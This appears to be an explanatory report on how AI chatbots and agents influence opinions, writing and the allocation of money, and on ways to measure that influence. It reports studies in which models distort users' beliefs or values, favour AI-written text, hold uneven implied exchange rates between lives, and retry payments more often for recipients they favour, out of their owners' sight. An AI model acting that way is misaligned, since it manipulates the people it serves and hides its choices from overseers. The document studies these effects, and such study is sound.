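The biggest obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention, and all of these experiments avoided it by paying participants. Outside a survey, few people would choose to spend ten minutes in a fact-filled argument with a chatbot about transport policy. The participants in Lin's study also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia, it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments, where voters hear opposing messages and can ignore any of them.

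*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving is too small to transform elections. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies at the time because campaigns could not easily get enough people to talk to them.

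*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted opinions on several policies, including a carbon tax. Such messages are less persuasive than a conversation, but they can reach more people because a campaign can put them in a leaflet or a social media post.

Earlier studies reviewed by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

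Companies that run chatbots can get people's attention much more easily. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they start these conversations themselves. Marek already uses a chatbot, so the company that runs it doesn't have to buy his attention as a campaign would. By deciding which positions its model will argue for, that company could influence a public debate even if every campaign had equal access to the model. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade Marek, so its effect in each conversation is probably smaller than in the experiments, but it reaches far more people.

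### Three points among a fifth of voters

Suppose a million people vote on the tram line, and 200,000 of them discuss it with chatbots that favour it. If support in that group rises by three percentage points, the tram line gains 6,000 yes votes, or 0.6 per cent of the votes cast. Those people would otherwise have voted no, so the gap between yes and no changes by 1.2 points. The chatbots therefore change the result only if the tram line would otherwise have lost by less than 1.2 points.

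| Situation | Shift in the whole electorate | Largest defeat it could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is the same day | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| The vote is a month later, and a third of the effect remains | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| The vote is five to ten months later, and a seventh remains | 0.09 points | 0.17 points |
| The vote is the same day, but only 2 per cent of voters were exposed | 0.06 points | 0.12 points |
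| Chatbots argue equally well for both sides | 0 | None |

The example gives a high estimate of the chatbots' influence, because it treats a three-point shift as three voters in a hundred changing their vote. In Lin's experiment, people moved two or three points on a preference scale, and many may have become only a little less sure about the candidate they still planned to vote for.

A 0.6-point shift would not change the result of a referendum that the tram line was losing by five points or already winning. It is also too small to influence politicians who follow opinion polls, since a typical poll of a thousand people can be wrong by about three points. In a general election it might change which party governs, but a new government inherits pensions, salaries and debts that take up most of the budget, so the shift would affect only the money that the new ministers could move.

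Purchases have no winning threshold, so a small shift in taste always moves some money, whereas a small shift in voting usually moves none and occasionally moves €30 million. If the same fifth of households moved 3 per cent of their food spending from meat to vegetables, and all households spent about the same, 0.6 per cent of the city's food money would go to different farms, whatever the other households did.

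### Writing with an assistant that has a view

Even if Marek never asks a chatbot for its opinion, he might use one to help write a letter to the council. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether writing assistants can influence their users' opinions. In the study, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for or against. The suggestions changed both the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts and those the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Users of such assistants often don't notice the influence, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026).

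Accepting the next few words from a writing assistant feels like saving time, so a writer may not notice that she is being persuaded, as she would in an argument with a chatbot. She may then come to believe what she has written, although the 2023 experiment measured this only immediately after the task.

The letter can also mislead the council even if Marek's views stay the same. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI help changes how readers see writers and their opinions. If an assistant makes a mild preference for trams sound like a firm demand, an official who counts the letters will misjudge what residents want.

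An AI assistant can influence people even when nobody has given it an opinion to promote. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style, changing both what they wrote and how they expressed it. The researchers had not told the model to promote anything, so this influence came from the model and its training.

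A change in writing style doesn't show that spending will change. A small experiment also can't show whether the Indian participants wrote differently the next day without the assistant. The effect could matter most where people have to write to get resources. If thousands of applicants for arts funding use the same assistant, the funder may receive proposals that are more alike than the applicants are, and so have fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

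### Distortion in real conversations

Experiments measure what a chatbot can do under instructions. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked at what happens when people use one normally. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone with less control over their own choices, and illustrated them with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

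- Reality distortion: the chatbot leads her to believe that the area is scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- Value judgement distortion: she knows the facts, but the conversation pushes her into accepting that economic needs should come first.
- Action distortion: she wants to protect the forest, but the public comment that the AI drafts for her does not express that.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, a chatbot might confirm someone's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of value judgement distortion, a user might say she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance. The stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time.

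Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Even so, at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent each of those about society and culture and those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

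These figures measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person deeply values or what she did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. They found none for value judgements, but a person whose values have shifted may never notice, and if she does, she may not go back and tell the chatbot.

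The study offers little evidence about what society spends money on. Most of the cases it describes involve partners, relatives, health or imagined conspiracies, and it did not measure votes or public spending. It covers only one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it could not track how a person's priorities changed over a year. It also has no comparison group. Some of the users who asked Claude to judge their partners might have got the same verdict from a friend, in which case Claude made little difference.

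In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is more worrying, because a company that trained its models to earn approval could end up rewarding this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged such replies nor discouraged them.

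### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Approval ratings are one part of a larger loop. Developers train a model on what people write and which replies they prefer. People who use the model pick up some of its ideas, then write more text and rate more replies, which developers use to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

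To apply their mathematical model to the tram line, suppose 100 residents are each trying to estimate how many passengers it would carry. Each one gathers some evidence, perhaps by counting people at a bus stop, and tells the chatbot her estimate. The chatbot combines everybody's estimates and reports the result. Each resident treats the chatbot's figure as new evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her evidence twice and becomes too confident. She then gives the chatbot her more confident estimate, and the cycle repeats. If confidence grows fast enough, it outweighs any new evidence, and everyone keeps roughly whatever error the early estimates contained.

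Whether this happens depends on trust. Give each resident's estimate a weight in the chatbot's calculations, and give the chatbot's figure a weight in each resident's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The residents get stuck on a wrong number if

number of residents × weight the chatbot gives each resident × weight each resident gives the chatbot > 1.

With 100 residents and weights of 0.1 both ways, the product is exactly 1, and the residents still reach the right answer. If the weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and they get stuck.

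Lock-in is harder than that suggests, because a chatbot with more users would normally give each of them less weight. If it averaged the 100 estimates, each would have a weight of 0.01, and the product would exceed 1 only if the residents trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. They leave open how much fact-checking, or knowledge that models gain without people, would weaken the loop. Their model also leaves out conversation between people.

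They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether a falling population is good for future generations. On all four, the group ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about human beings, because the same language model played every person and the authority, and the artificial people never saw new evidence from outside.

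In the best test, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a website offering free access to ChatGPT. The researchers measured how varied the subjects of the messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion.

| Prediction | What the data showed |
|---|---|
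| Variety falls over time | It fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Variety starts to fall faster when a new version of the model arrives | It did so on the main measure after all three version changes they could test |
| Individual heavy users become less varied after new versions | Variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant |

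The version changes are the strongest evidence, because most other influences on what people write about, such as the news, don't change on the day a website updates its model. But a new version also answers differently, and people may use it for different things, or ask about fewer subjects, without changing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why variety dropped and call their evidence preliminary.

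The data are therefore consistent with a feedback loop but do not establish one. They also show no sign of lock-in, which would require beliefs to persist when people meet good evidence against them. The persuasion experiments are evidence against lock-in, at least from single conversations, because about six sevenths of the change in people's opinions had disappeared within ten months. A loop could still entrench beliefs if people heard the same thing from a chatbot every week. Companies that run chatbots could test this by randomly assigning users to different versions for a year and comparing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a similar test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

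## What AI systems choose when they allocate

An AI system can redirect money without changing anyone's mind if people let it choose for them. Suppose a council hands an AI system €10 million for neighbourhood projects. If residents would have spent €8 million of it on the same projects, the system has authority over €10 million but has redirected only €2 million. If it had matched them on every project, it would have redirected nothing. Its choices could move away from residents' preferences the next year, because the developer may update the model and the council may no longer ask residents what they want.

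Researchers estimate how much an AI system would redirect resources by giving models and people the same choice and measuring the difference between their answers. Many of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures are probably different for current models.

### Voting on a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) builds on an online experiment in which 180 university students chose among 24 projects for Zurich, with 60,000 Swiss francs to spend. The researchers gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 the same list and instructions, had each model cast 180 votes, and compared how the students and the models ranked the projects.

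The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of projects in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. GPT-4 scored 0.39, so it put about 70 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the students. LLaMA-2 scored −0.04, no better than a random list. The students' rankings from different voting methods had an average tau of 0.81 with one another.

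GPT-4 heavily favoured transport, especially cycling, possibly because the prompt described the voter as a university student and the model relied on a stereotype. LLaMA-2 leaned towards cheap projects and projects for children, while the students leaned towards expensive ones. The students also varied more. When they could approve any number of projects, some approved two and others all 24, whereas GPT-4's median was five.

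Yang and colleagues then gave each artificial voter a persona based on one student's stated interests, and GPT-4's score rose to 0.54. But the model followed the personas too closely. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave such projects an even larger share. A council that polled artificial residents in this way would get more self-interested votes than its real residents would cast.

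Language models can also turn votes into a list of projects. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested three open models on 24 budgets of $400,000 or $500,000, each with about 75 voters. The models had to find the affordable set of projects with the most approvals, so their answers could be checked against an algorithm's. Models given only the voters' age, sex and education were competitive with models given the votes, and sometimes did better. But if a council skipped the vote and relied on these guesses, the model could not detect that elderly graduates in that city, for example, wanted something different from what it predicted.

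### Dividing money and choosing jobs

Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28 per cent on average, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that language models tended towards an even split, though Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away most of the money and Qwen was more self-interested.

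A model has no use for the money and gives up nothing by being generous, so the game is a poor test of its character. It is a better test of how much the prompt affects an allocation. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the same model gave away 49.1 per cent with a generous persona and 22.1 per cent with a selfish one, with all other wording the same. On €1,000, that difference is €270, which is more than the gap between the average person's gift and an even split.

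Models also differ from people in how much their choices vary. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) repeated a field experiment on job preferences with AI models in place of people. One of its five parts concerned working from home. People value this differently, so the share who choose it changes gradually with the pay offered. The language models' choices changed more abruptly, because once a model judged one job better, it tended to choose that job every time. Models trained specifically for decisions, such as ranking customer requests, matched the human pattern more closely.

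A model could be right about the average person and still serve many people badly. If half of a company's staff would give up 5 per cent of their pay to work from home and half would not, an assistant that made the same choice for everyone would choose wrongly for half of them.

### A preference for text that AI wrote

Funders, shoppers and editors often choose between things they know only from a description. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models' recommendations depend on whether a human or a language model wrote the description. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a rival text for each item. They then showed both texts to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which item to recommend. The table gives the results when GPT-4 wrote the rival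 text.

| Item | Models chose the AI-written text | People chose the AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Product advert | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstract | 78% | 61% |
| Film summary | 70% | 58% |

People also liked the AI-written abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference for them may reflect better writing. That explanation fits the product adverts less well. But the human comparison comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the gap was smaller for products and papers and disappeared for films.

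Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help will lose out, and that the price of a good model will become a "gate tax". The tax would be higher if each model preferred its own prose, because applicants would have to guess which model the funder used.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether models favour their own text, using nearly 22,000 valid choices from the same data, in which each of the five models judged texts by all five. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, the gap between models and people on GPT-4's product adverts was 41 to 59 points. In these tests, replacing a model with a person would therefore change the choices far more than replacing it with another model. In the recruitment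 simulation, however, models also strongly preferred their own CVs to those written by other models, so the preference for their own text may depend on the kind of text.

The re-analysis also found that many choices depended on which text came first. In the runs that recorded this, order decided the choice for a median of 40 per cent of items. Laurito and colleagues had shown every pair in both orders to reduce this effect. A funder that compared each pair of proposals only once, in order of arrival, would let arrival order decide many grants.

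### Lives, dollars and forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models a broader question, which was what state of the world they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". From many such answers, with the order swapped, the researchers fitted a score called a utility to each outcome. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that

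probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), and the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better these scores predicted its choices. Contradictory loops, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers then worked out exchange rates by asking about different quantities of the same thing. For each kind of outcome they fitted a curve of the form

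utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b.

If a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is 2.3. This is roughly the rate reported for GPT-4o, although the model might deny having such a preference if asked directly. Because of the logarithm, the rate is very sensitive to the difference in b. If that difference were 1.4 instead of 2.3, the rate would be four to one.

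*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exchange rates like these hold when a model is working on a task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order of preferences barely changed, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. Within that order, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was about two and a half times the lowest.

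In the school essay condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script condition and for none in the other conditions. Rewording a question had much less effect. In a related test of how one model ranked countries, the writing task produced significant changes in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent.

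Critics of forced-choice tests have a good case. Nobody deploys a model to choose between outcomes as unrelated as a parrot and a nuclear war by answering with one letter. The model can't ask for more information, decline or split the difference, and its answer has no consequences. Trhlik and colleagues add that the bare question, which earlier researchers had treated as neutral, produced some of the least typical answers. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer these criticisms, because they also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This supports the order of a model's preferences but gives little support to the ten-to-one rate, and it still tests what models write rather than what they do with money.

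Evidence from agents is rarer and more useful. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to transfer money to a named recipient with a payment tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted each model's attempts. Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient, and less often when the researchers assigned them the same recipients. If a real payment system failed twice and worked on the third attempt, the recipients that a model favoured would be paid more often, and the model's owner would never see it make a choice.

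### Advice that follows the headlines

In 2026, Entrepreneur's *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* reported that AI models pick crowded, expensive shares, citing only "one recent study". It was summarising a Wall Street Journal article about Colin Edsman's trading agents, republished by Hindustan Times. That article quotes a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The quoted words match a summary of *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026), which collected daily share recommendations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

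In one study, a version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and consistently put 18 to 20 per cent of the money into Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026). Institutional Investor reports that semiconductor companies made up 41 per cent of the average model portfolio. The recommended companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and the researchers concluded that media attention drove most of the choices.

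The portfolios beat the S&P 500 index, but the researchers found no statistically significant abnormal return, meaning a return beyond that of similar shares over the same period. The models also traded heavily. Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios* gives an average daily turnover of 3.13 per cent for ChatGPT 5.0 and 9.05 per cent for Claude. Over 250 trading days, that amounts to replacing the whole portfolio about 8 times for ChatGPT and 23 times for Claude, with trading costs each time.

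These results compare the models with passive benchmarks, so they don't show what the same households would have bought without the models. Many would have bought stocks in the news anyway, and someone like Ana, who wants to own chip makers, would have held Nvidia. An index fund also holds a lot of Nvidia because the company is large. The models' influence on a saver is only the part of the 18 to 20 per cent that she would otherwise have put elsewhere.

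The company that AI systems favour can also change. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) simulated many investors following one model's advice, and 31.57 per cent of their money went to Apple.

Models also favour AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups but in only 41 per cent of those about investments.

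Nobody can say how often AI ought to appear, so the researchers also tested the models on a question with a known answer. They asked the models to estimate salaries for about 2,000 American jobs whose standard pay is in government records. The models overestimated pay by 11 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for closely matched other jobs. Changing only a job's title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more. A student who relied on these estimates would think the extra pay for AI jobs was nearly four times what it is. If many students did so, too many might train for AI jobs.

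### When everyone asks the same model

One student with a bad salary estimate mainly harms himself, but when thousands of people or institutions use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. This is called correlated choice.

Suppose a researcher sends a good proposal to 100 foundations, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. On average, 10 will reject it whether people or a model decide, but the mistakes are distributed differently.

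| Who decides | Wrong rejections on average | What usually happens | Chance that all 100 reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different person at each foundation | 10 | Between 4 and 16 reject it | Practically zero |
| One shared model at 50 foundations, people at the other 50 | 10 | About 5 reject it, but one time in ten about 55 do | Practically zero |
| One shared model at all 100 | 10 | None reject it, but one time in ten all of them do | 10% |

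Almost every good idea finds a funder when reviewers judge independently, but one in ten finds none when all funders use the same model, even though the model is exactly as accurate as the people it replaced. The middle row suggests that funders can use AI and still avoid this outcome if enough reviewers make independent mistakes.

Adding more copies of the model doesn't reduce the error rate. If three independent reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of error and the majority decides, the panel is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Three copies that always make the same errors are still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

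In practice the overlap would be smaller than in the last row, because foundations would write different prompts and show proposals in different orders. Models are sensitive to such differences, which makes their exchange rates unreliable but would also make their users' mistakes less alike. Buying from a different company provides less variety than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of leading closed models were 87 per cent farther from the human average than people typically are from one another, and that most leading models clustered near the same extreme profile.

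The models differ from one another, though. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models with people on 30 tasks that involve value judgements. All six differed significantly from people on 21 of the tasks, and at least some of the models differed from one another on 27.

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that the returns of hedge funds that use AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds, which is a reason to doubt that AI must make investors behave alike. But a hedge fund can pay for its own data and build its own models, and it profits by finding trades that its rivals have missed. The situation of savers who ask one of four popular chatbots what to buy is much closer to the one in the last row of the table.

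### What instructions can change

Instructions override a model's defaults most reliably when they state the goal precisely. Damle and Faltings told models to maximise approvals within a budget, so the models could still make errors but had little room to favour cycle lanes, for example. An instruction like "Spend this on good projects" would leave most of the decision to the model.

Companies usually instruct a model through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. *Benevolent Dictators?* found that short system prompts had little effect on how models divided money, but that elaborate ones, such as DeepSeek's and Grok's, made several models significantly more generous. The Claude and DeepSeek models stayed mostly stable. A company could therefore change how some models split a budget through a system prompt written for another purpose.

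Developers can also change a model's defaults through further training. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using US census profiles and trained a model towards its preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions not used in training.

Some developers publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. These let businesses and users change many defaults but keep certain limits fixed. In the payment experiment, all the models refused to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity", and GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 attempts and the Trump campaign in 47 of 50. Refusal counts can't show whether a model is following a written rule or a habit from training, which matters to anyone who wants to change the behavior.

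Published rules cover forbidden recipients better than they cover ordinary choices. A rule against political donations doesn't determine how to divide €10,000 between a food bank and an animal shelter, or how many times to retry if the shelter's payment fails. The person giving the instruction could specify both, but only if she thought of them in advance.

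## Measuring influence by counting: shares of money, compute and decisions

Experiments like the one with the broken payment tool show how a model behaves when it makes one particular choice, but not how much of a country's money or lawmaking depends on such choices. To measure that, researchers have mostly proposed counting the money AI systems handle, the chips that run them and the decisions they take part in. A statistics office can repeat these counts every quarter, but the easiest ones measure how much people use AI, and people can use it a great deal without losing any say over the result.

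### Six things to count

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators for the economy, culture and politics. They supply no data for them, though some published figures come close.

One proposal is to track AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, as a category separate from labour and capital. The usual statistics don't have this category. The US labour-share series, for example, divides business output into workers' compensation and everything else, so AI's earnings mostly end up in the same category as rents and factory profits. Statisticians would also have to decide how to value AI's work. Suppose a translation agency used to pay translators €600,000 a year and now pays €200,000 for AI that does the same job. AI's contribution could be the €200,000 the agency pays or the €600,000 the work used to cost. If the AI company then halves its price,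 the measure based on payments drops to €100,000, although AI still does all the translating.

The share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make is a better guide to influence, but companies record who approved a decision more often than who thought of it. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions among the things researchers still need to develop. The share would also depend heavily on the definition of "major". A takeover would be a major decision, but SKAI's one vote in eight would seldom settle it. A lending model that approves 5,000 small loans might not make any major decisions, even if the loans add up to more than the takeover.

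Unsupervised AI spending is easier to measure, at least in small parts of the economy. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $250 million in late October 2026. That is an upper limit on what agents there had invested without supervision, because some customers approve each trade. Companies' AI purchasing agents may well spend more than savers' agents, but companies have no general duty to publish what those agents buy.

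Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how much widely consumed content AI makes. The limit to widely consumed content matters because only what people read could change what they want. If AI wrote 90 of every 100 new articles but readers spent 95 per cent of their time on the other ten, AI's articles would account for only 5 per cent of reading time. Mixed authorship makes the share harder to measure, since a journalist may draft an article herself and let a model rewrite half of it. A rising share might also mean only that campaigns and advertisers were using AI to write the same messages for less money.

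The complexity of legislation is a rough guide to whether people can still understand the rules they live under. Parliaments publish their laws, so researchers could count words, cross-references or nested clauses going back decades. But laws grew longer and more complicated well before language models existed, and an important choice made by a model can go unnoticed in a very simple bill, as with the traffic threshold for level crossings. Asking the members who voted for a bill to explain what it does would be more informative.

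AI's role in law and policy is too broad to measure with one number. Figures exist for single cases, such as the at least 1,400 humanities grants that DOGE ended after running them through ChatGPT, or the at least 2,000 consultation responses that Britain's Consult tool sorted into themes, but adding them together would be meaningless. A useful count would cover one stage at a time, such as the number of rules each year in which a model wrote the binding text and the number in which it wrote only the background.

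### The labour share

The labour share is the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It matters here because people who receive less of the income direct less of the spending, and because a falling share may mean that firms need workers less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 per cent of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary, and the agency plans to publish a revision on 8 December.

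A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the income from the whole economy), has also fallen. It was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The article also lists several causes besides AI, including cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive firms. As the share fell steeply over the past few years, corporate profits rose to a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income.

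Some of the fall in the labour share comes from measuring output before subtracting depreciation, the expense of replacing equipment as it ages. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman cites an estimate that depreciation takes up about 17 per cent of gross income, and he adds that computers wear out quickly. A firm that produces 100 and pays its workers 55 has a labour share of 55 per cent. If it buys AI chips that raise its output to 110, and the extra 10 all goes on replacing the chips as they wear out, the labour share falls to 50 per cent, although the workers and the owners each receive the same as before.

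Workers' average real hourly compensation still rose 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. Even if AI had caused the whole fall in the labour share, money and influence would have shifted from workers to shareholders, some of them workers with pensions. The labour share is therefore poor evidence that AI systems have gained influence, but it is a reasonable early warning about implicit control. Jason Draho, a strategist at the bank UBS, expects that "politics start to push back" if the share keeps falling sharply, in which case voters would be using explicit control to protect their implicit control.

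### Delegating and collaborating

Usage data are more direct evidence of what AI systems do. Anthropic's Economic Index distinguishes augmentation, in which people collaborate with Claude, from automation, in which they delegate to it. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of business uses through its API, which lets a company's software send requests straight to a model, and in about 50 per cent of uses of its chat product, Claude.ai.

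The newer figures are less clear. Augmentation made up 53 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52 per cent the previous November, according to PPC Land. Automation through the API fell sharply over the same three months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. If so, businesses took back little of the work they had delegated.

A share of conversations also gives every conversation the same weight. A request to tidy a spreadsheet counts as much as one to propose an investment, and PPC Land lists automated trading and market operations among the API uses that largely run without a person. Anthropic (2026) tried to go further in January by adding a measure of how much autonomy each user gives Claude. The measure comes from asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, so if Claude tends to misjudge its own independence, the whole series will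 be wrong in the same direction.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news. Its starting point is gradual disempowerment. Putting the indicators on a single page makes trends easier to notice, but a dashboard is limited by the counts it uses, and many of the available counts measure use rather than influence.

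### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Measurement is most developed for AI research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some based on experiments and surveys, others on company records. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets.

The easiest to collect is probably the capital share of research spending:

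capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

A company that spends €600 million on compute and €400 million on staff has a capital share of 60 per cent. If agents replace a quarter of the staff and compute costs stay the same, the share rises to 67 per cent, which is the kind of change the metric is meant to detect. But if no staff are replaced and the price of renting chips rises by 60 per cent, as it did for Nvidia's H100 in the year to 2026, the share rises to 71 per cent. Bigger training runs and wasteful use of chips would also raise it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

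They also mention a more ambitious version, the network-adjusted capital share, which would estimate how far a process could keep going without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A laboratory with few researchers still depends on the people who build chips, run power stations and repair cooling systems. This version would be much harder to calculate, but it is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because institutions stop depending on people only when their whole supply chain does.

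How a company uses its compute helps to interpret the capital share. Chan and colleagues would have companies break down their compute use into training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and running models for their own staff. If staff use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably automating its own work rather than just getting bigger. For example, if customer use rises from 40 units to 60 and staff use from 10 to 15, both have grown by half. If staff use rises from 10 to 45 instead, agents have probably taken over some of the research.

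Public estimates are too coarse for this, and companies treat the detailed figures as highly sensitive. The distribution also covers only the compute that agents use, not the compute they assign to other jobs.

The most direct measure of influence is a survey that staff would complete whenever the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff could report, for example, that AI generated the options people chose from, or that people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. These records would give the company evidence of agenda control, which hardly any other statistic captures. Staff might play down AI's part to protect their reputations, so the company would need to check their answers against drafts and logs.

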